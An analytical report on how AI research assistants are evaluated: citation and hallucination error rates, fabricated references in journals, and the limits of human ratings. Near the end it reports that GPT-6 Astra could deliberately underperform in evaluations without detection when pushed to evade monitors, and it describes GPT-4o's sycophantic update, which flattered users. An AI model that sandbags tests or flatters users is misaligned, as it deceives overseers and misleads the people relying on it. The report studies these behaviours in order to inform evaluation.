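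Even these margins are too narrow, because the statements came from only three reports. Statements in the same report rely on the same data and may share the same mistake. If correctness were correlated at only 0.05 within each report, the 102 statements would be equivalent to about 38 independent ones, and the overall margin would grow from 8 to 13 points. Sampling one statement from each of 102 reports would have given a better estimate of Kosmos's accuracy in general.

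Experts could at first mark a statement as "unsure". The researchers reviewed these cases, clarified the statement or supplied more information if it was unclear or incomplete, and then asked for a definite verdict. This reduces the effect of unclear wording on the verdicts, but an ordinary reader sees only the original wording.

According to Mitchener and colleagues, each account of a discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. At an error rate of 20.6 per cent, an average account would contain about five wrong claims, which a researcher would have to identify and discard. If errors were independent, only about 0.3 per cent of accounts would contain no wrong claims.

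### Facts checked against medical reviews

Checking claims one by one takes so much expert time that evaluators often have an AI judge do most of the checking. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions?* with SciConBench, a set of 9,107 questions based on Cochrane reviews. These reviews combine the evidence on a medical question, and many doctors treat them as the best available standard.

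The researchers tested eight models and research agents on up to 268 questions from reviews published after the models' training data ended. Language models split each written conclusion into single facts, and GPT-5.4 mini labelled each fact as supported by the review, contradicted by it or not supported.

To test the judge, two doctors each labelled 129 facts, which took an average of six minutes per fact, or about 13 hours per doctor. A third doctor settled disagreements. The first two agreed 69 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.52. The judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, so it was a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but the doctors often disagreed about what a review supported.

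Depending on the system, between 44.8 and 84.0 per cent of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Systems often reversed the effect of a treatment or misdescribed the quality of the evidence. Among consumer products, the share of conclusions with a contradiction was 50.8 per cent for OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, and 56.3 per cent for Google's AI Overview, although both could have found the review online.

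These are rates per conclusion. If each conclusion contained 24 facts and errors were independent, a contradiction in 44.8 per cent of conclusions would correspond to about 2.4 per cent of facts, and 84.0 per cent to about 7.3 per cent. The per-conclusion rates matter more to someone who relies on the whole conclusion, while the per-fact rates are closer to what a reader would find by checking facts at random.

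Counting by conclusion also magnifies the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly labelled 2 per cent of sound facts as contradicted, 38 per cent of conclusions made up of 24 sound facts would appear to contain an error. The doctors' final labels included only 19 contradicted facts, too few to measure the judge's sensitivity precisely. Even if it had caught 16 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60 to 97 per cent. The contradiction rates may therefore be much too high or much too low.

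Jung and colleagues also report a score called factual precision, which multiplies the share of supported facts by the share that are not contradicted. A conclusion with 20 facts, of which ten are supported and two contradicted, scores 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9). The other eight may be true statements that the review does not mention, so the score does not mean that 55 per cent of the facts are false.

The best research agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had a factual precision of 0.63 when it could find the Cochrane review itself and 0.44 when the researchers blocked access to it. The lower score better indicates how the agent would handle a question that nobody has reviewed yet. An evaluator who uses published answers as a standard should check whether the assistant simply found them.

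### Hallucinations and missing citations

In August 2026, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues showed in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* how much a system's measured hallucination rate depends on separating false content from poor citation. They studied three open-source systems in which several language models pass material to one another. One model may search the web, another may summarize the results, and another, called the orchestrator, may assemble the final report.

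An AI judge checked whether the material given to the model supported each sentence. If it didn't, the judge labelled the sentence a hallucination. If it did, the judge checked whether the supporting material had a source and whether the sentence carried over all the citations it needed. A faithful sentence could therefore still have a missing or incomplete citation.

To test this procedure, two graduate students both labelled the same 50 sentences from Nvidia's AI-Q, and a third person settled disagreements. The students' agreement had a kappa of 0.71. The judge matched the human labels for 76 per cent of sentences, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

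The judge found mistakes of some kind in 16.8 per cent of the sentences it sampled from MS-Agent's orchestrator, 30.9 per cent for AI-Q and 92.5 per cent for TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. Of the mistakes in AI-Q's final reports that began with the orchestrator, only about 31 per cent were hallucinations. An evaluator who counted them all as hallucinations would have overstated the number about threefold.

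The procedure can also miss errors because it treats the material each model receives as correct. If a search model misreports a paper and the orchestrator repeats the mistake, the orchestrator still passes. Hirsch and colleagues had to trace errors back through each step to find where they began. Checking the final text against the original papers would catch such errors but wouldn't show where they came from.

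In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked claims against the web pages cited for them. They tested 14 language models as research agents, using AI judges calibrated through human review. In the strongest models' reports, over 94 per cent of links worked and over 80 per cent led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was only 39 to 77 per cent. A rater who clicked on a few links and saw pages on the right subject would have thought the reports far more accurate than they were.

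### Looking up the source

Fabricated citations are the easiest hallucinations to count, because an evaluator can look up the cited work in a database. *OpenScholar* counted GPT-4o's fabricated citations by looking up the titles the model listed, not by using ratings. The preprint's abstract and Nature Asia both report that 78 to 90 per cent were fabricated, although the detailed figure for biomedicine is higher.

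The average computer science answer cited 5.7 papers, of which 4.5 did not exist. Most of the real papers had abstracts that did not support the claims.

On the 108 questions in the human study, GPT-4o without retrieval scored 0.7 out of 100 on the combined measure of citation precision and recall, yet raters found 69.7 per cent of its answers useful. They may have been right that the text was informative, but a developer could not have learned from their scores that almost none of the citations worked.

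More recent systems cite web pages as well as papers. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the cited links worked. They looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed those with an archived copy as stale and those without one as hallucinated.

By this test, the ten models and agents hallucinated between 3 and 13 per cent of their links. The rate was 10.7 per cent for research agents and 4.8 per cent for simpler models with web search. Most of the difference came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which had a rate of 13.3 per cent and supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 per cent, lower than the rates of six of the eight simpler models.

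Rates per link also don't show how many links a report contains. Google's agent gave 113 links per query, about 15 of them hallucinated at its average rate. OpenAI's gave 41, including one or two that were hallucinated.

Rao and colleagues describe their figures as conservative lower bounds, partly because they did not count a page as dead if it blocked automated visits. But the archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as hallucinated. The total share of links that are dead does not depend on the archive. In a separate test with questions from 32 fields, that share was 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

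### Why published rates differ

These studies report error rates from 3 to over 90 per cent, mainly because they count different things.

| Study | What counted as an error | Who or what checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentence without full support from its citations | People | 48.5% |
| Mitchener and colleagues | Statement that an expert refuted | Experts | 20.6% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Failure of factual accuracy, strongest models | AI judges | 23–61% |
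| Rao and colleagues | Dead link with no archived copy | Program and web archive | 3–13% |
| Jung and colleagues | Conclusion with a fact that contradicted a review | AI judge | 45–84% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Unfaithful or badly cited sentence from an orchestrator | AI judge | 17–93% |

The table cannot be used to rank the systems, and none of its figures is an overall hallucination rate for AI research assistants. The same product could invent 3 per cent of its links, leave 25 per cent of its claims unsupported and make at least one false statement in most of its reports.

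The figures also go out of date quickly. The newest models that Jung and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in late 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Newer models may make fewer errors, but a developer would need a new sample to show it. A company that quotes a rate should give the system's version and date, along with the definition and unit it used.

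### What people, databases and AI judges each find best

Databases are best at detecting fabricated citations. A program can look up every reference in a report within minutes, while few experts notice invented citation details unless told to check. Developers can run the check before a user sees the answer, although a successful lookup shows only that a source exists. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links in the final answers fell below 1 per cent. The tool still could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because of paywalls or sites that blocked it.

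AI judges are most useful for finding unsupported claims when they are given the source passage. They can compare thousands of claims with their sources, which is impractical for a panel of experts. But a lenient judge, like the one Hwang and colleagues tested, makes the assistant look better than it is.

People can correct a judge's count by checking a random sample of its decisions. Suppose a judge examines 1,000 claims and flags 150 as unsupported. People check 100 of the flagged claims and find that 60 are real errors, which implies about 90 in all 150. They also check 100 of the 850 unflagged claims and find six errors, which implies that the judge missed about 51. The estimated total is 141 errors, or 14 per cent of the claims, with a range of roughly 10 to 18 per cent.

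This method requires only 200 human checks and does not assume a sensitivity. Checking unflagged claims is essential. If people had checked only the flagged ones, they would have corrected the false alarms but missed a third of the errors, and their estimate would have been 9 per cent. The checkers still have to read the sources carefully, because the estimate will not include any errors they miss in the sample.

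Subject experts are best at detecting false statements that have no citation or that match a source which is itself wrong, and at judging whether a conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. No database lists such errors, and a judge that sees only the cited passage may lack the information to recognise them. The experts who tested Kosmos could detect them because they checked each statement against evidence they found themselves. Experts who read a whole report and give it a 4 for accuracy are doing a much quicker check, and their score cannot replace checking each statement.

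## Can good ratings show that a system is safe to use?

A university library that wants to offer an AI research assistant to its doctoral students will probably have ratings to go on and little else. Suppose the librarians read that experts found 80 per cent of an assistant's answers useful, as they did with the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar, and conclude that students can safely rely on it. Their conclusion depends on five further premises:

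- The rated questions resemble the ones users will ask.
- Raters catch the errors that matter.
- Users check answers as carefully as raters do.
- The system stays the same after the test.
- False answers are the main harm the system can cause.

If any of these is wrong, an assistant could have excellent ratings and still be unsafe.

### Test questions and real questions

Haddad and colleagues had a language model sort 30,000 of Asta's queries by what the user wanted, with some queries in more than one category. Of the queries to the report-writing tool, 51.6 per cent explored a broad topic and 28.2 per cent asked about a concept, and evaluators write questions like these too. But 6.2 per cent asked for a draft of an academic document, and 5.7 per cent asked for citations or evidence. One user wanted to prove that a stronger brainwave signal might be due to greater mental effort.

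An assistant could answer that request with real papers, accurately summarized, and still mislead the user by leaving out studies that found the opposite. A rater scoring the answer for relevance might prefer the one-sided version because it is what the user asked for. A test of neutral questions would not reveal the problem.

People also read reports differently in real use than raters do. Asta's users skipped the introduction of a report 43 per cent of the time, and in over half of reports they opened sections out of order. If the introduction warned that all the evidence came from animal studies, many users would have missed it, while a rater who had to score the whole report would probably have seen it. Half of users also returned to earlier reports, typically hours later, so an error can mislead the same person more than once.

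### Invented references in published papers

Some errors made by AI systems end up in the scientific literature. Two audits in 2026 counted one kind, references to papers that do not exist.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched almost 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers for fabricated references and published their results in *The Lancet* in May. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, they found that 4,046 of 97.1 million references were probably fabricated, or about one in 24,000. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. That is about a tenfold rise. Both outlets also report a twelvefold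 rise in fabrication, which presumably counts references instead of papers.

The second audit is a preprint by a different Zhao from the one who led SciArena. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked up each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove non-academic items and repair garbled titles, and searched Google Scholar for what remained. Some real references always fail such a search. The researchers therefore took the failure rate before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as the normal level and counted only the excess:

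hallucinated references ≈ total references × (current failure rate − earlier failure rate)

Their estimates for August 2025 were:

| Source | Share of references hallucinated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

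If those trends continued to December, the four sources gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

The preprint's estimate for PubMed Central in a single month is twice the total that Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. HealthDay (2026) reports that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23 per cent of them. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the excluded references probably contained many of the fabrications. According to Practical Neurology, the team's validation estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications the method missed. The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum. The preprint's figure is less certain for a different reason, because it is a statistical excess and does not identify which references are false.

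Neither audit shows which tools the authors used. Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they mention paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI. In the preprint, fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields. This suggests that language models are responsible, but they could be ordinary chatbots that cite from memory rather than research assistants. The audits therefore give no error rate for research assistants that raters scored highly, but they do show that invented references often get past the people who are supposed to check them.

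### What expert reviewers let through

Before a journal publishes a paper, other scientists read and judge it, much as raters judge an assistant's answer. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published. They found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references were still there, even though authors, reviewers and editors had all had a chance to remove them.

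The comparison is a little unfair to reviewers because it leaves out papers that journals rejected, and few journals ask reviewers to look up every reference. Moderators at arXiv do not aim to check references either, and the researchers estimate that 78.8 per cent of non-existent references passed moderation there. But most rating studies also do not ask raters to look up references, so a panel may well miss non-existent ones for the same reason.

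For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about checking references and received 94 valid responses. Of those who reviewed papers, 76.7 per cent did not check references thoroughly. The team's own experience shows why: 16 people needed about a month to check by hand the 2,530 citations that their software had flagged in 56,381 computer science papers. Only 739 of those citations were invalid, so 71 per cent of the warnings were false alarms.

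Raters also have to recognise which errors matter. In the *Lancet* audit, 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but one paper had 18 out of 30. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision depends on how far the reference supports the paper's results. Resnik's distinction is more useful for judging whether an assistant is safe, because an invented reference in a background sentence wastes a reader's time, while one that supports the choice of a drug dose could harm a patient.

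A rating form could separate the two by having raters mark whether each error would change what a reader concludes or does next. That would not help with errors raters cannot see. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University considers wholly invented references the "low-hanging fruit" and expects more trouble from real references that an AI system has used inaccurately or selectively.

### How often users open the sources

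Some developers argue that errors are tolerable because users can check the citations. Whether that makes an assistant safe depends on whether users check them.

Haddad and colleagues have the most relevant figures because they observed people using a research assistant. Users opened a cited paper's page from 5.5 per cent of the reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8 per cent of those it rated as low quality. They were therefore less likely to check the reports that needed it more. Most people probably click because a paper looks interesting, which would explain why better reports attract more clicks.

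These percentages understate how often users checked answers, because the researchers counted clicks on Asta's source excerpts separately. The rate of those clicks rose by 27 per cent between a user's first and fourth queries, so people seem to learn to use the excerpts.

People who use general AI tools rarely open the sources these tools cite. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Users clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in about 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary. The researchers tracked clicks on only the first three cited sources. Many of the searches must also have been trivial, so scientists reading a literature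 review would probably click more often.

People may check few references even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of their answers. The students clicked ChatGPT's references most often, at a rate of about 12 per cent. Their satisfaction scores were still mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few for a reliable percentage, but the study suggests that high satisfaction scores don't show that people checked the answers.

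Surveys produce higher figures for how often people check AI answers than browsing records do. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British Ipsos survey claimed to click through to links. It is a comment article on a study by a publishers' association that has an interest in the result. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. People may overstate a habit they know they should have, or count a single click last month as clicking through. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5 per cent of researchers admitted to copying reference entries into their papers without checking them.

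How safe an assistant is depends partly on how often its users catch its errors. Suppose two laboratories give the same assistant the same ratings and ask it 1,000 questions each, and 2 per cent of its answers contain a serious error. Members of the first laboratory catch 80 per cent of these errors, so four of the 20 get into their work. Members of the second catch 10 per cent, so 18 get through. By this measure, the assistant is more than four times as dangerous in the second laboratory, despite its identical ratings.

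Users who need the most protection may be the least like the raters. Zhao and colleagues found that, on arXiv, the last-named authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than those on similar papers without them. OpenScholar's raters all had at least three years of research experience. Experienced scientists could approve an assistant because they would notice its mistakes, but a new doctoral student might miss them.

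### A system that changes after the test

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened even though the company had collected human judgements before release.

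The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them, training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, illustrates the risk of training on ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style, and nobody had a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version.

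This is OpenAI's own account of a general chatbot, and it doesn't include the ratings. Still, it is a clear case of a system that did well with users but behaved badly. Each user presumably judged whether a reply was pleasant or helpful to them, and a flattering reply often is. Sycophancy would be just as hard to notice in a research assistant. The user who wanted to prove a point about brainwaves might have given a high rating to an answer that simply agreed.

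The episode also shows how quickly a rating can go out of date. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Any research assistant that uses a commercial model can change in the same way, even if its makers have not altered their own software. Repeating the ratings after each update would be expensive. A study the size of Hwang and colleagues', with 200 questions, two annotators per question and about $25 per ranking, costs about $10,000 in wages, so repeating it for five updates would cost about $50,000.

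The literature a model searches will change even if the model doesn't. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. An assistant or a careful user who looks up such a title will find an entry that seems to confirm it. The researchers' own check accepted a title if Google Scholar listed several papers citing it, so an invented paper could pass once enough authors had copied the reference. A lookup that catches nearly all fabricated citations this year may therefore catch fewer later.

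### Useful answers to dangerous questions

Suppose someone asks a research assistant how to make a virus spread more easily between people. The assistant finds the right papers and writes a clear, accurate and complete answer with a source for every step. On OpenScholar's form, that answer would deserve a 5 for organization, coverage and relevance, and a 5 for usefulness because the reader could trust it without checking. An answer with a serious mistake would score lower, even though the mistake might prevent a disaster.

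Safety tests reverse this scoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an automated attacker tries to get harmful help from the model over several turns of conversation. Responses score worse if they could meaningfully assist a harmful request. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts.

That is a much stricter standard than an average rating. A person who wants dangerous information can keep asking, and needs only one useful answer. If a model gives unsafe help in 1 per cent of attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance that it resists all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

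Many biologists have good reasons to ask about viruses, so refusing every sensitive question would not be a solution. OpenAI therefore plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Anthropic releases the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), Fable is the version for general use and has additional safeguards for high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Raters comparing answers about galaxy clusters would have little reason to prefer one form to the other, and their scores would not measure the safeguards.

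Accurate answers can also do harm that is visible only when many answers are examined together. Zhao and colleagues studied papers that contained hallucinated references, because language models had probably suggested some of the real references in those papers too. The real references favoured authors who were already productive and widely cited, more so than references in similar papers did. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. If language models do favour such authors, assistants could direct attention away from less established scientists without stating anything false. A rater who sees one answer with ten sound references cannot detect this, because it would require comparing the references in thousands of answers.

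### When the system knows more than its raters

A rater can judge an answer only as far as they can check it. Suppose a rater can check a share *k* of an assistant's answers, accepts the correct ones among these, and also accepts every answer they cannot check because it looks plausible. If a share *a* of all answers is correct, whether or not the rater can check them, the share accepted is

*k* × *a* + (1 − *k*)

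A specialist who can check 80 per cent of a system's answers, and accepts the rest on trust, will accept 92 per cent of all its answers if the system is right 90 per cent of the time. A rater working outside their field might be able to check only 12 per cent, like the outsiders who took the GPQA test. If this rater also accepts the rest on trust, they will accept 94 per cent of answers from a system that is right only half the time. The worse system gets the better rating because its rater can check so few of its answers.

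Real raters are more suspicious than this, and some choose "I don't know" if the form allows it. But the problem grows as systems take on harder questions. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Very few people could judge such work unaided. These claims concern mathematics, where experts can in principle verify each step of a proof. Nobody has shown that a literature assistant knows more about a topic than the scientists who work on it, but it can easily know more than a doctoral student from a neighbouring field, and many panels consist of such students.

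Some models reason about how they will be graded or monitored, and OpenAI has checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of this. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do worse in an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI does not claim that Astra does this on its own. Still, if a model can tell a test from ordinary use, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

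Evaluators can narrow the gap by recruiting raters with deep expertise, splitting answers into single claims, and asking about recent findings that the rater knows but the system has not seen. AI-generated critiques help only if the rater can assess them.

### What developers use to judge safety

Developers publish a major new model with a system card that describes how they tested its abilities and risks. Human judgement has several roles in the 2026 cards, but average scores for clarity or usefulness are not the main evidence of safety.

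To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI chose difficult conversations from real use and measured the share of responses that did not break its safety policies. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, because it chose cases that earlier models had handled poorly. People and AI models also attacked the system to find its weaknesses, which is called red-teaming, with the AI models generating attacks automatically. The human testers were trying to make the system fail, whereas a rater scores whatever answer the system gives.

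OpenAI also looked for misconduct in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, the company added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Similarly, a panel that finds no errors can at best set an upper limit on the error rate.

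Tests of honesty can also include human feedback. The honesty chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 system card has a section titled "Human feedback", and its other sections cover factual questions, factual honesty in several languages, and questions with false premises.

Such tests can reward behaviour that raters might dislike. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a set of deliberately hard factual questions in 12 languages. The model answered "Unsure" 55.2 per cent of the time and was wrong 12.1 per cent, the lowest error rate of the models compared. A panel that scored usefulness might well have preferred a model that guessed. In the test of false premises, Mythos Preview responded honestly 80.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

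A test for hallucination protects users only if a bad result can stop a launch. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches. It promised that hallucination and reliability problems could block future launches, even when user ratings are good.

These cards also cover general models. A research assistant adds its own search, instructions and way of attaching citations, and each can introduce errors that the model's developer never tested for. The company that builds the assistant has to test the finished product and cannot rely on the model's safety results instead.

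### What ratings do well

The strongest argument for human ratings is that people notice failures nobody thought to test for. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it had no test for sycophancy, and its only warning came from expert testers who thought something was wrong. Users' approval misled the company, but the testers' doubts were human judgements too, and OpenAI concluded that it should give such spot checks more weight. People evaluating a research assistant therefore have good reason to read raters' comments before averaging their scores.

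Evaluators can also use ratings to compare systems on qualities that no database or answer key covers, such as whether an overview is readable or leaves out an important school of thought. Comparing systems requires weaker assumptions than claiming that one is safe. If raters miss errors equally often in both systems, the one with fewer reported errors is probably better, even though neither count is right. The comparison is misleading mainly when one system's errors are harder to spot, as they may be in confident or very long answers.

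Defenders of ratings can fairly point out that researchers made citation errors long before they used language models. In the papers that Xu and colleagues checked, an average of 0.89 per cent contained an invalid citation between 2020 and 2024, and the figure rose to 1.61 per cent in 2025. The expert-written answers in the OpenScholar study also scored poorly for citations on the automatic measure. A library that refused every imperfect assistant would send its students back to methods that also produce errors. The library needs to know whether students make fewer serious mistakes with the assistant than without it, and a rating study could help to answer that if it followed the students' work through to the end.

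A small panel can often identify a system that makes frequent serious errors. Suppose a fifth of an assistant's answers contain a serious error and a rater notices half of those. The rater then has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one serious error when reading 30 answers. If only 1 per cent of answers contain a serious error, the chance falls to 14 per cent. The library could have a few subject experts read 30 answers to its own students' questions before spending money on a more elaborate evaluation. If they find several serious errors, it can turn the assistant down without working out its exact error rate.
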